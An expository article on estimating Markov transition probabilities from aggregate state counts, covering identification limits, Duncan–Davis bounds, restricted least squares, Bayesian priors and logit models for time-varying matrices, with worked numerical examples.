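# Estimating Markov transition probabilities from aggregate counts when the data do not determine the matrix

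## What aggregate counts reveal about movement between states

A Markov chain models movement among a fixed set of states at regular intervals, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Economists apply it to farms that change size class, and sociologists apply it to people who enter and leave work. When individuals have been followed, the chances can be estimated by counting. If 600 farms were small last year and 450 of them are small this year, the chance of staying small is about 0.75. Often, though, only totals are available. A census office publishes the number of farms in each size class but not which farm moved where, because following the same farms for years is expensive. Piet (2011) points out in *Assessing structural change in agriculture with a parametric Markov chain model* that such totals are the usual data in agricultural economics. In *A convex approach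 for Markov chain estimation from aggregate data*, Mascherpa, Ringh and colleagues (2025) mention other populations whose members an observer can count but not tell apart, including space debris, pedestrians in anonymised phone data and wild animals.

Statisticians have tried to recover transition probabilities from totals since the early 1950s. They began with least squares and later added prior beliefs, samples of observed moves and the random variation in the counts. By 2026 they were borrowing from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a mass from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. The same obstacle limits all these methods, which is that different movements can produce the same totals. If ten farms leave a size class and ten others enter it, its total is unchanged, as it would be if a hundred left and a hundred entered.

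### The basic equation

A state is one of a fixed set of categories, such as a farm size class, and each individual is in exactly one state at each date. The transition matrix P has a row and a column for every state. Its entry P(i,j) is the probability that an individual in state i at one date is in state j at the next. The entries lie between 0 and 1, and each row sums to 1 because an individual who starts in state i must be in one of the states at the next date.

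The Markov assumption is that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. A farm that grew into its size class last year has the same chance of growing again as a farm that has been in the class for twenty years. The model usually also assumes that all individuals in a state face the same probabilities.

Aggregate counts are the numbers of individuals in each state at each date, and shares are those counts divided by the total. To see how P connects one date's shares with the next, take 1,000 farms, 600 of them in state 1 and 400 in state 2. Suppose a farm in state 1 stays there with probability 0.75, and a farm in state 2 moves to state 1 with probability 0.25. Then about 450 farms stay in state 1, about 100 join them, and the next count is 550. The general rule does the same sum for every state. If s_i(t) is the share of state i at date t, then

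s_j(t+1) = Σ_i s_i(t) P(i,j),

where the sum runs over all the starting states i. This is the basic equation, and nearly every method for aggregate counts starts from it. For a population of limited size it holds on average, since 450 is only the expected number of stayers. The chance deviations shrink as the population grows.

For a single period, the basic equation holds without any assumption. The period's flow table records how many individuals went from each state to each state, so its row totals are the counts at the start and its column totals are the counts at the end. Dividing each entry by its row total gives probabilities that satisfy the equation exactly, which is why Pelzer, Eisinga and Franses (2001), in *Estimating transition probabilities from a time series of independent cross sections*, call their two-state version an accounting identity. The assumptions begin to matter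 when an analyst applies the same P to another period. Suppose a size class contains some farmers who never change class and others who change often. Those who change often leave first, so the average for the class drifts and no single matrix describes the whole series, even though no individual farmer's behaviour has changed.

The equation also applies only when no farms enter or leave the population. In practice farms close and new ones open, so analysts either add a state for "outside the industry" or, as Piet did, work with shares and leave out entry and exit.

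### Counting unknowns and equations

With K states, P has K² entries. Each row must sum to 1, which leaves K(K − 1) unknowns, or 2 for two states, 20 for five and 90 for ten. Each observed transition, meaning a pair of successive dates, supplies one basic equation per state. One of these is redundant because shares sum to 1 at both dates, so T transitions supply at most T(K − 1) independent equations. The number of equations can match the number of unknowns only if T is at least K, so a five-state model needs at least five transitions, or six dates.

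With K states, it generally takes at least K transitions to determine the matrix, and even K may not be enough. The basic equations for state j involve only column j of the matrix, and their coefficients are the starting shares, which are the same for every column. Whether the equations determine the matrix therefore depends on the table of starting shares, which has a row for each transition and a column for each state. If K of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, at most one matrix can satisfy the equations. With fewer independent rows, the problem is underdetermined, meaning that it has more unknowns than independent equations, and usually many matrices fit the counts equally well. The exceptions occur when the counts force some probabilities to be 0 or 1. For instance, if every state is occupied at the start and everybody ends up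 in state 1, one transition is enough to show that every entry in column 1 is 1.

Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, give the same condition for ecological inference, a problem more familiar to political scientists. Researchers use each precinct's totals to try to work out how members of each racial group voted, because the secret ballot hides individual votes. A precinct corresponds to a period, a racial group to a starting state, and a vote to the state at the next date. Much of what is known about one problem therefore holds for the other.

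Three different things can leave an analyst short of equations, and they call for different remedies.

The series may be too short for the number of states. Piet cites a 2002 study by Karantininis that sorted farms into 19 categories over 15 census years. Nineteen states give 19 × 18 = 342 unknowns (Piet prints 324, which is 18 × 18), but the 14 transitions between censuses give only 14 × 18 = 252 equations. Five more censuses would have provided enough equations in principle, as would merging the categories into 14 or fewer, though the estimates would then be less detailed.

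A long series does not help if the shares barely change. Most transition matrices have a steady state, a set of shares that the matrix leaves unchanged from one period to the next, and a population left alone moves towards it. Once the population reaches the steady state, each new transition repeats the same K − 1 independent equations, so (K − 1)² of the unknowns remain free, or 16 out of 20 for five states.

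If the matrix P can differ in every period, each transition adds K − 1 equations and K(K − 1) unknowns, so there are K times as many unknowns as equations, however long the series is. Miller (2007), in *Behavioral Foundations for Conditional Markov Models of Aggregate Data*, calls the estimation problem ill-posed in this case. Cho and Manski describe the same problem for two groups and two candidates, where each additional precinct adds one equation and two unknowns. No aggregate counts could refute a model in which the matrix changes freely, because a matrix whose rows all equal the new shares will fit any two successive counts. Under that matrix, an individual's next state does not depend on the current one.

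The estimates therefore depend heavily on constancy, as Cho and Manski show with two precincts. In the first, 150 Black and 350 white voters cast 300 Democratic votes out of 500. In the second, 350 Black and 430 white voters cast 400 out of 780. If each group voted Democratic at the same rate in both precincts, the equations have a single solution, in which 19 percent of Black voters and 78 percent of white voters chose the Democrat. If instead both groups voted Democratic at the same rate within each precinct, that rate was 60 percent in the first and 51 percent in the second. Whites in an all-white neighbourhood may well vote differently from whites in a mixed one, and because both assumptions fit the totals perfectly, the fit is no reason to believe in constancy.

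### A case with two states

A numerical example with two states shows all of this. The probability of staying in state 1 is a, and the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 is b, so the other two entries of the transition matrix are 1 − a and 1 − b. The shares of state 1 at three successive dates are p0, p1 and p2. The true values, which the analyst does not know, are a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. They give state 1 a steady-state share of 0.5.

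Suppose the share of state 1 goes from 0.60 to 0.55. The basic equation is

0.60a + 0.40b = 0.55.

That is one equation with two unknowns. If b = 0, then a = 0.55/0.60 ≈ 0.917. If b = 1, then a = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. Every pair on the straight line between these two points fits equally well, so a can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.917 and b anywhere from 0 to 1. One such pair is a = b = 0.55, where the starting state makes no difference.

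Now a third count arrives, and the share is 0.525. It adds the equation

0.55a + 0.45b = 0.525,

and the only pair that satisfies both is a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The solution of two such equations is a fraction whose denominator is their determinant, here p0(1 − p1) − (1 − p0)p1. Multiplied out, this is p0 − p1, the change in the share over the first period. In full,

a = [p1(1 − p1) − (1 − p0)p2] / (p0 − p1),
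b = [p0·p2 − p1²] / (p0 − p1).

If the share does not change, the denominator is zero and the equations have no unique solution. If it changes a little, the solution is unique, but the small denominator magnifies every error in the counts. An error of size e in the last share changes a by (1 − p0)e/(p0 − p1) and b by p0·e/(p0 − p1) in the opposite direction.

If the same population starts closer to its steady state, the shares are 0.51, 0.505 and 0.5025. Exact arithmetic still gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. But if the last share is misread as 0.5075, half a percentage point too high, the solution becomes a = 0.26 and b = 0.76. Both are valid probabilities, so nothing in the output reveals the mistake. They imply that about 75 percent of the population changes state in each period, three times the true 25 percent. The same misreading changes the estimates far less when the series starts at 0.60.

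| Shares of state 1 | Change p0 − p1 | Exact solution | Last share 0.005 too high | Movers per period, true and estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.55, 0.525 | 0.05 | a = 0.75, b = 0.25 | a = 0.71, b = 0.31 | 25% and 30% |
| 0.51, 0.505, 0.5025 | 0.005 | a = 0.75, b = 0.25 | a = 0.26, b = 0.76 | 25% and 75% |

This can happen even if the census is flawless. With these probabilities, chance alone makes the next share of a population of 7,500 deviate from its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.005. The problem also gets worse over time, because the distance from the steady state shrinks each period by the factor a − b, here one half. The share that began at 0.60 is within a percentage point of 0.5 after four periods, and each later count adds very little information.

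The mistaken pair still has its steady state at 0.507, close to the true 0.5, because shares near a steady state determine the ratio of the transition rates in the two directions, but not how much movement there is. The shares stay at 0.5 whether 1 percent or half of each state moves to the other each period.

Mascherpa and colleagues had the same problem with five states. They simulated 100 individuals moving under a known matrix for 2,000 successive transitions, far more than the five that their condition for a unique estimate requires. Averaged over repeated runs, the estimated matrix had almost exactly the right steady state, with shares that differed from the true ones by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its entries were less accurate. The true probability of staying in state 1 was 0.48, and the estimate was 0.39. The true probability of staying in state 3 was zero, and the estimate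 was 10 percent. Part of this error comes from their method, which tends to spread probability evenly and so fills in entries that should be zero. The estimates were better when they repeated the simulation with a true matrix that had no zeros. Still, the counts carried so little information that the method's tendency affected the estimates even with 2,000 observations. They recommend observing several separate episodes that start from different shares, because each adds information about how the population moves toward the steady state. Gourieroux and Jasiak (2020), in *Time Varying Markov Process with Partially Observed Aggregate Data*, also find that a steady-state episode identifies fewer quantities, in a setting where some of the counts are missing as well.

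Survey data show a similar pattern. Pelzer and colleagues took a Dutch panel of women aged 20 to 64, interviewed yearly from 1986 to 1995, and treated each year as a separate cross-section, ignoring the links between one year's answers and the next. They fitted a model with constant rates of entering and leaving the labour force, and estimated these at 0.445 and 0.480. The linked panel data showed that the actual entry rate was between 0.076 and 0.128 a year and the exit rate between 0.066 and 0.113. The estimated rates imply a long-run participation rate of 48 percent, within the observed range of 40 to 56 percent. The model therefore got the level of participation about right but overestimated movement in and out of the labour force by a factor of four or five. Weak movement in the shares does not fully explain the error, because participation rose throughout the decade, and rates that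 differ with age, schooling and children violate the assumption that one matrix applies to everyone. The cross-sections alone would not have revealed the size of the error. Pelzer and colleagues became suspicious because the estimated rates were implausible.

### The feasible set and its bounds

When the counts do not determine a single matrix, an analyst can still describe the feasible set, which contains every transition matrix consistent with the counts and the rules of probability. In the two-state case, the feasible set after one transition is the line segment of pairs from a = 0.25, b = 1 to a = 0.917, b = 0. After two transitions, it is a single point if the share has moved. A quantity is identified if perfect data of the given kind would fix it at one value. Cho and Manski stress that a larger sample does not solve a lack of identification, because the problem comes from the type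 of data and would persist with an infinite number of individuals.

For a single transition, simple reasoning gives the limits on any entry, however many states there are. Take the 1,000 farms again. State 1 ends the period with 550 farms, and only 400 farms started anywhere else, so at least 150 of the 600 that began in state 1 must have stayed. At most 550 can have stayed, since that is all the farms there are in state 1 at the end. Divide by 600 and the limits on a are 0.25 and 0.917, as before. In general, if state i starts with share s and state j ends with share r, then P(i,j) lies between

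max(0, (r − (1 − s))/s) and min(1, r/s).

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis introduced bounds of this kind in 1953, for tables of this shape. Cho and Manski reproduce their example, the employed women of Chicago in 1940. Of 409,853 women, 27,601 were nonwhite, and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Those totals alone leave the share of nonwhite women in domestic service anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. But even if every nonwhite woman had been a domestic servant, the other 6,073 domestic servants would have been white, so the share of white women in domestic service lies between 1.6 and 8.8 percent. Similarly, aggregate counts bound transition probabilities most tightly for states that hold most of the population.

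When the matrix is constant over several transitions, the bounds on its entries are too laborious to work out by hand. But the basic equations are linear in the entries of P, as are the requirements that rows sum to 1 and that no entry be negative, so a linear program can compute the bounds. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns under linear conditions. To bound P(i,j), the analyst runs it twice, once to minimise the entry and once to maximise it. Any weighted average of two feasible matrices is also feasible, so every value between the two results occurs in some feasible matrix.

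The method works for any weighted sum of entries, which often matters more than a single entry. In the two-state case after one transition, the proportion of the population that changed state is 0.60(1 − a) + 0.40b, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.85 over the feasible set. The minimum is the net change in the share, which is what a reader of the raw totals sees, and the true figure is 0.25. Bounds on forecasts work in much the same way. Outside knowledge can be added as extra conditions. If the analyst is sure that at least half the individuals in each state stay put, then a is at least 0.5 and b at most 0.5. The bounds on a are now 0.583 and 0.917, and those on the proportion of movers are 0.05 and 0.45. These ranges are still wide, but about half as wide as before. Cho and Manski say that an assumption has identifying power if it narrows the set in this way, and they recommend finding out what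 the data alone imply before adding any assumptions.

The entries of the matrix depend on one another, so separate limits for each entry do not describe the whole set of feasible matrices. In the two-state case, a can be 0.25 and b can be 0, but not both at once, because a = 0.25 requires b = 1. A forecaster who picks one value from each range will usually get a matrix that contradicts the counts. In 2002, Cross and Manski studied tables with any number of rows and columns. They showed that the groups' feasible average outcomes, taken together, form a convex set (one without dents or holes) with a finite number of corners, which a computer can work through.

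The bounds are uncertain when the shares come from a sample. Voronin (2024), in *Linear programming approach to partially identified econometric models*, develops an estimator for the value of a linear program whose coefficients are estimates. The estimator remains valid even when the true answer is a single point. Khandamiryan and Semenova (2026) study linear systems with too few equations, including unemployment models, and use covariates (measured characteristics of the individuals) to help bound the solutions. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* relaxes constancy instead of dropping it. It lets each group's behaviour vary linearly with the make-up of its district, and accepts bounds in place of a point estimate. Its test collection has 8,430 two-by-two datasets with known true values, compared with about a dozen in earlier work.

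The feasible set can also be empty. Cho and Manski treat this as a useful diagnostic, because if no constant matrix satisfies the equations, the transition probabilities are not constant. That inference is sound for perfect data, but real counts also vary by chance. Suppose the two-state population, after shares of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.525, has a share of 0.52 at the fourth date. The earlier counts allow only a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, which predict 0.5125, so no matrix fits all four dates. The probabilities may have changed, but in a population of 7,500 the gap is one and a half standard deviations, and chance produces a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. When a series has more equations than unknowns, an exact fit is unusual, and the analyst has to look for the matrix that comes closest.

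## Least squares under probability constraints, 1952 to 1970

In *Finite Markov Processes in Psychology* (1952), the psychologist George Miller used least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to scattered points, to look for this closest matrix. He wanted to describe learning experiments, such as one in which a rat runs down the corridor of a T-maze and turns left or right. The two states are "correct" and "wrong", and the experimenter knows how many rats turned the correct way on each trial.

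### Regression on the previous shares

Any candidate matrix P predicts each date's shares from the shares before. For state j, the prediction misses the observed share by

s_j(t+1) − Σ_i s_i(t) P(i,j).

Least squares picks the entries of column j that make the sum of the squared misses, over all transitions, as small as possible. This is an ordinary linear regression of state j's share on the previous shares of all the states, with no constant term. Its coefficients are the estimated probabilities of moving into j. Let X be the table of starting shares, with one row per transition, and Y the table of shares one period later. The regressions for all the states together give

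P̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

The inverse exists only if X has K independent rows, the same condition under which exact counts determine the matrix. The rows of P̂ sum to 1 automatically, because adding the K regressions gives a regression of 1 on shares that sum to 1, and coefficients of 1 fit that perfectly.

Miller invented data for ten rats over twenty trials. Five rats chose correctly on the first trial, seven on the second, and nine on the last. The regression estimates that a rat that chose correctly has a probability of 0.92 of choosing correctly on the next trial, and a rat that chose wrongly has a probability of 0.39. Miller gave standard errors of 0.04 and 0.13. The second is about three times the first because only about a fifth of the choices before the last trial were wrong, which leaves little information about what rats do after a wrong choice.

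Miller then wrote out two sets of individual records that both add up to these counts. In the first set, rats that were correct stayed correct at a steady rate, between 0.92 and 0.98. In the second, that rate climbed from 0.72 in the early trials to more than 0.9 in the late ones, so the matrix was changing. The rats in the first set switched their choice 20 times in 190 steps, and those in the second 48 times. The regression gives the same estimates, 0.92 and 0.39, for both sets. Miller concluded that the successive totals alone are not enough to check whether the matrix is constant, and he thought a constant matrix inadequate for most learning data anyway.

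The loss of information comes entirely from pooling the rats. When Miller applied his formula to a single animal, whose share of correct choices on each trial is either 0 or 1, it reduced to counting transitions. The estimated probability of going from a wrong choice to a correct one was the number of times the animal did so divided by the number of times it started from a wrong choice.

Critics rejected Miller's proof of the formula, and the statistician Leo Goodman published a clearer one in 1953. Ordinary least squares gives every error equal weight, but some shares vary more by chance than others. With Miller's estimates, the chance variation in the next share is about twice as large when half the rats are correct as when all of them are, because a rat that has just been correct is more predictable. Madansky (1958), in *Least squares estimation in finite Markov processes*, derived an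 estimate that gives less weight to the noisier observations. It is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true matrix as data accumulate, and it makes better use of large samples than the earlier estimates. The errors for different states are also linked, since an individual counted in one state is absent from the others. McGuire (1969), in *More on Least Squares Estimation of the Transition Matrix*, used these links as well, and showed how to avoid the negative variances that Madansky's weighting could produce. This method, generalised least squares, stayed in use. Jones (2005), in *Estimating Markov Transition Matrices Using Proportions Data*, applied a variant of it to American data on loans in default.

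The economist Lester Telser used the regression in 1963 for the shares of any number of alternatives in successive periods. He also let the probabilities vary over time, as M. C. Hallberg did for agricultural firms in 1969. By 1963 it was clear that the regression's main defect was that it could estimate probabilities below zero or above one, even with better weights.

### Keeping the estimates between 0 and 1

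Suppose that the population with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25 has 2,000 farms, and that 1,020, 1,010 and then 1,024 of them are in state 1. The shares are 0.51, 0.505 and 0.512. The expected value of the last share under the true matrix is 0.5025, so the observed share is 0.0095 too high by chance, about one standard deviation for a population of this size. With two transitions and two unknowns, the regression fits the shares perfectly, but its solution is a = −0.18 and b = 1.22, which would give a farm in state 2 a 122 percent chance of moving to state 1.

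Lee, Judge and Takayama (1965), in *On Estimating the Transition Probabilities of a Markov Process*, and Theil and Rey (1966), in *A Quadratic Programming Approach to the Estimation of Transition Probabilities*, solved this by building the rules of probability into the fit. The problem becomes:

minimise Σ_t Σ_j [s_j(t+1) − Σ_i s_i(t) P(i,j)]²

subject to P(i,j) ≥ 0 for every entry and Σ_j P(i,j) = 1 for every row.

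Because each row must sum to 1 and no entry can be negative, no entry can exceed 1. Minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints like these is a quadratic programme. The sum of squares and the permitted region are both convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Lee and colleagues tried this restricted least squares on real and invented data, and judged from a limited number of examples that it was a systematic way to get valid probabilities. Judge and Takayama (1966) treated it as one case of a general method for regressions in which the analyst knows beforehand that some coefficients must lie within certain limits.

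The programme has to fit all the columns at once. If an analyst forbids negative coefficients but runs a separate regression for each state, the rows no longer sum to 1. In the example, they sum to 0.97 and 1.03.

Solving the example properly gives a = 0.03 and b = 1.00. These are valid probabilities, and they predict shares of 0.506 and 0.511, compared with 0.505 and 0.512 in the data. But they imply that 98 percent of the population changes state every period, when the true figure is 25 percent. The true matrix has a sum of squared errors almost forty times as large, so a closer fit does not indicate a more accurate matrix in this example.

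This happens because the population is close to its steady state, where the counts carry little information about how much movement there is. The sum of squares therefore forms a long, narrow valley along the line where the average of a and b is close to 0.51. The valley floor is almost level, so a small chance error can move the lowest point from one end to the other. Here the error moved it past the end of the permitted region, and the constraints brought it back only to the edge, so the rest of the error remained in the estimate.

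A matrix fitted to real data can go wrong in the same way, as one does in Davis (1971), *Future Structure of the Texas Cattle Feeding Industry*. Davis had the number of Texas feedlots in six size classes for each year from 1962 to 1969. That makes seven transitions and 35 equations for 30 unknowns, enough on paper. The number of lots for 16,000 or more cattle grew over those years from none to 40, while the number for under 1,000 fell from 1,600 to 1,300. Restricted least squares gave this matrix, in percent per year:

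| From \ to (capacity in head) | Under 1,000 | 1,000–1,999 | 2,000–3,999 | 4,000–7,999 | 8,000–15,999 | 16,000 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000–1,999 | 20 | 47 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000–3,999 | 0 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000–7,999 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| 8,000–15,999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 28 |
| 16,000 and over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

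The growth of the largest class makes sense, but the estimates for the middle classes do not. They imply that each year a third of the lots in the second class skip the third and land in the fourth, more than half of the fourth drop to the third, and 87 percent of the third drop to the second. These flows run in a circle and largely cancel in the totals, so the counts cannot rule them out. Davis had no records of individual feedlots to check, but it is hard to believe that so many lots in the third class shrink every year in an expanding industry. The 23 zeros in the table are also typical, because when the unconstrained solution has negative entries, the programme puts the answer on the edge of the permitted region, where some entries are exactly 0. Such a zero is not evidence that a move never happens.

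Restricted least squares does not make up for missing equations either. After the single transition from 0.60 to 0.55, every pair in the feasible set, from a = 0.25, b = 1 to a = 0.917, b = 0, is a minimiser, and which one the analyst gets depends on the software. An algorithm that moves from corner to corner will report one of the two ends, while one that approaches from inside the permitted region will stop somewhere in between. Both answers are correct, but the software may not warn the user that there are others.

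All the matrices that minimise the constrained sum of squares predict the same shares, even when none of them fits the data exactly. An analyst can therefore replace the observed shares with these predicted ones and run linear programs to find the smallest and largest possible values of each entry. If the two values differ, the data have not determined that entry.

### Ruling out moves in advance

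Sometimes the analyst knows that certain moves cannot happen. A machine that nobody repairs does not get better, and a person with ten years of schooling does not go back to having nine. Setting the matrix entry for such a move to 0 adds an equation to the system. This zero carries information from outside the counts, unlike one that the programme happens to return.

With three states, the matrix has six unknowns. If individuals can stay or move forward but never back, the three entries below the diagonal are 0. This leaves two unknowns in the first row, one in the second, and none in the third, because an individual in the last state has to stay there. With K states, the same rule halves the number of unknowns, which is otherwise K(K − 1).

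In a hypothetical example, 1,000 machines are all sound at the first date. At the second date 800 are sound, 150 worn and 50 failed, and at the third 640 are sound, 225 worn and 135 failed. Since every machine started out sound, the first transition gives the first row of the matrix as 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At the same rates, 120 of the 800 sound machines become worn in the second transition. If failure is final, the other 105 worn machines at the third date must already have been worn at the second, so a worn machine stays worn with probability 105/150, or 0.70. Three dates then determine the whole matrix, although three states generally need four. If mechanics may have repaired some of the 50 failed machines, those could make up as many as 50 of the 105, and the probability of staying worn could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.70.

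Wrongly setting an entry to zero distorts the other entries, because they must compensate for it. Suppose an analyst of the two-state population assumes that nobody moves from state 2 to state 1. The transition from 0.60 to 0.55 then gives a = 0.917, but the true value is 0.75. The next transition, from 0.55 to 0.525, would require a = 0.955, and this disagreement suggests that the assumption is false. With only one transition, the analyst would have no such evidence.

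Weaker knowledge can go into the programme as an inequality, as it can into the bounds. If Davis had required at least half of each class to remain in that class, the circular flows could not have been as large as they were.

### How the estimators behave in repeated samples

A single data set with an unknown matrix cannot show how good an estimator is, so Lee, Judge and Cain (1969) compared the methods available at the time using sampling experiments in *A Sampling Study of the Properties of Estimators of Transition Probabilities* (*Management Science*). The researcher chooses a matrix, simulates individuals moving according to it, and keeps only the share of individuals in each state in each period. The researcher then uses each method to estimate the matrix from those shares. Many repetitions show how far each method's estimates tend to miss and in which direction. The study also supplied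 some of the first information about how restricted estimators behave with time series data.

For the two-state population, a short calculation can replace the simulation. It fixes the first two shares at 0.51 and 0.505 and lets the third vary by chance as the true matrix implies. With 2,000 individuals, the unconstrained solution contains an impossible probability in about 62 percent of samples. With 7,500 individuals, this falls to 38 percent. Starting the series farther from the steady state, at 0.60 and 0.55, has a larger effect than increasing the population, reducing the figure for 2,000 individuals to under 2 percent.

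In the 62 percent of those samples where the unconstrained solution is impossible, the restricted estimate lies on the edge of the permitted region, with an entry of exactly 0 or 1. In the other 38 percent, it equals the ordinary regression estimate. The restricted estimates therefore do not follow a normal distribution, and standard errors like Miller's do not describe them. Christodoulakis, in *Markovian credit transition probabilities under inequality constraints*, notes that the restricted estimator is consistent but has an unknown distribution, so tests of the probabilities are not readily available. For American credit portfolios from 1984 to 2004, Christodoulakis instead used Bayesian methods, which give each probability a distribution from the start.

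### Likelihood and prior

T. C. Lee, George Judge and Arnold Zellner developed Bayesian and maximum likelihood estimators in a 1968 paper. In 1970 they published a book on the whole problem, *Estimating the parameters of the Markov probability model*.

Maximum likelihood chooses the matrix under which the observed counts are most probable. The basic equation gives the probability that an individual picked at random is in state j at the next date. If q_j(t+1) is that probability and n_j(t+1) is the observed count, the method maximises

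Σ_t Σ_j n_j(t+1) log q_j(t+1), where q_j(t+1) = Σ_i s_i(t) P(i,j),

under the same constraints as before. In large populations this comes close to restricted least squares with each squared miss divided by the expected share. An error of one percentage point then counts forty times as much in a class with 2 percent of the farms as in a class with 80 percent. That is sensible, since chance moves a small share by less. For data like Davis's, where one class held more than 80 percent of the feedlots, the weighting can change the answer a good deal. In the two-state example, both shares are near one half, and maximum likelihood gives practically the same a = 0.03 and b = 1.00.

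The formula also simplifies by treating the new counts as one random draw from the whole population, when they are a sum of separate draws, one for each starting state. In the two-state example, this overstates the chance variation by a third. The likelihood depends on P only through the predicted shares, so matrices that predict the same shares have the same likelihood. When the data do not determine the matrix, maximum likelihood therefore has as many solutions as least squares.

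A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the matrix before seeing the counts. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which describes the analyst's beliefs afterwards. Lee, Judge and Zellner gave each row a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

Π_j P(i,j)^(γ_ij − 1).

The Dirichlet prior is a natural choice because it puts probability only on rows that sum to 1 and have no negative entries. Pasanisi, Fu and Bousquet (2010), in *Estimating Discrete Markov Models From Various Incomplete Data Schemes*, explain that γ_ij − 1 can be read as imaginary data. Setting these values to 8 and 2 in a two-state row is like having watched ten individuals, of whom eight stayed and two moved. When the analyst has observed transitions, they are added to the imaginary ones. Aggregate counts can't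 be added this way, so Pasanisi and colleagues use a computer to draw a large random sample of matrices from the posterior.

If every γ_ij is greater than 1, the posterior has a single peak with no zeros in it, so the problem of many solutions disappears. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior. With the earlier shares of 0.51, 0.505 and 0.512, an analyst who expects most individuals to stay put might give each row eight imaginary stayers and two movers, so that the prior peaks at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The posterior then peaks at about a = 0.80 and b = 0.21, far closer to the truth than the least squares estimate of 0.03 and 1.00. But an analyst who gives each row five stayers and five movers gets about a = 0.51 and b = 0.51. In both cases the 2,000 real individuals hardly move the estimate from the prior's peak, so its accuracy depends on how well the analyst chose the ten imaginary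 individuals in each row.

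## Transition matrices that change over time, from 1963

Most early methods estimated a single matrix for all periods. Hallberg (1969), in *Projecting the Size Distribution of Agricultural Firms*, tested the assumption of a constant matrix on Pennsylvania's frozen-milk plants from 1944 to 1963 and rejected it. Some predictions made with a constant matrix were wrong. Such a matrix also cannot answer many of the questions that forecasters ask. Smith, in *A Conditional Approach to Projecting Farm Structure*, written for the US Department of Agriculture, pointed out that it can extrapolate a trend but cannot account for changing economic and social forces.

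Even a small change in the matrix can badly distort an estimate that assumes the matrix is constant. Take the two-state population with shares of 0.60 and then 0.55. Suppose both probabilities fall by one percentage point in the second period, to a = 0.74 and b = 0.24. The third share is then 0.515 instead of 0.525, and the formulas for a constant matrix give a = 0.83 and b = 0.13. The estimate of a rises by eight points, although the true value fell by one. The estimates imply that about 15 percent of the population moves each period, although the true figure is still about 25 percent.

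Hallberg's remedy was to make each probability depend on outside factors, including features of the industry's structure, through multiple regression. With a single covariate z, such as a price, this means

P(i,j,t) = α_ij + β_ij z(t).

If every regression in a row uses the same covariates, the fitted probabilities in that row sum to 1. But because the regressions are linear, a fitted probability can fall below 0 or above 1. For example, if the probability of staying is 0.75 at the average price and rises by 0.1 for each unit of price, it reaches 1.05 at three units above average.

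Hallberg could see individual plants move. With counts alone, the analyst has to put the straight line into the basic equation, which gives

s_j(t+1) = Σ_i α_ij s_i(t) + Σ_i β_ij s_i(t) z(t).

This is a regression on the previous shares and their products with the covariate. It doubles the number of unknowns, and when the price changes slowly the products look much like the shares, so the regression has trouble separating the two. Karantininis (2001), in *Information Based Estimators for the Non-Stationary Transition Probability Matrix*, names Telser's 1963 paper and Hallberg's as the first attempts to tie the matrix to outside variables. *The Estimation of Nonstationary Transition Probabilities*, from the early 1970s, still described estimation from counts as an unsolved problem and proposed solving a series of quadratic programmes.

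### Logit rows

In 1977 the economist Elizabeth MacRae replaced the straight line with a curve that cannot leave the permitted range. Each row of her matrix is a multinomial logit, a standard model for choices among several options:

P(i,j,t) = exp(β_ij·z(t)) / Σ_h exp(β_ih·z(t)), with β_iK = 0.

Here z(t) is the list of covariates, whose first item is always 1, and β_ij·z(t) is their weighted sum. Every entry lies strictly between 0 and 1, and every row sums to 1. The last state's coefficients must be set to 0 because only differences between the sums affect the probabilities. In a two-state example, suppose the probability of staying is 0.75 at the average price, which gives log-odds of about 1.10. If each unit of price adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the probability rises to 0.83 one unit above the average price and to 0.93 three units above it.

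The unknowns are now the coefficients, whose number does not grow with the length of the series. With m covariates, including the constant, there are K(K − 1)m coefficients. T transitions supply at most T(K − 1) equations, so an analyst needs at least Km transitions. A model with five states and six covariates needs at least 30 transitions, or 31 years of annual counts. Entropy methods, which economists began to use for this problem in the 1990s, can include covariates when the series is shorter.

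When the states have a natural order, as size classes do, an ordered logit needs fewer coefficients. It assumes that each farm has an unobserved size on a continuous scale, and that thresholds divide the scale into classes. A farm from class i ends up in class j or lower with probability

F(c_ij − β_i·z(t)), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and the probability of landing exactly in class j is the difference between two such values. Each row has one set of covariate coefficients and its own thresholds c_ij. Storm, Heckelei and Mittelhammer (2014), in *Bayesian Estimation of Non-Stationary Markov Models Combining Micro and Macro Data*, counted the coefficients for six covariates:

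| States | Multinomial logit | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 72 | 32 |
| 5 | 120 | 45 |

By the same reasoning, the ordered version with five states needs only 12 transitions, but a covariate can only shift a whole row up or down the scale. The ordered logit cannot represent higher feed prices driving some middle-sized farms to close and others to expand. Storm and colleagues also give the example of political parties, which an analyst might treat as unordered or order from left to right.

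Estimates could be poor even when there were, in principle, enough equations. Storm and colleagues simulated 10,000 individuals over 100 periods and estimated the coefficients from the counts alone. In the ordered model, the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients was 0.02 with three states, 0.43 with four and 1.98 with five, even after they dropped the runs in which their algorithm had visibly failed. The errors were partly due to the algorithm, which often failed to converge when given only counts.

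A change in a covariate can add information. When a population has settled at its steady state of 0.5, its aggregate shares do not show how many of its members move. Suppose a price then changes and stays at its new level, and the share goes from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.575. If the new matrix is the same in both periods, it must have a = 0.80 and b = 0.30. A population with less movement, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.15, would also have gone to 0.55, but then to 0.59.

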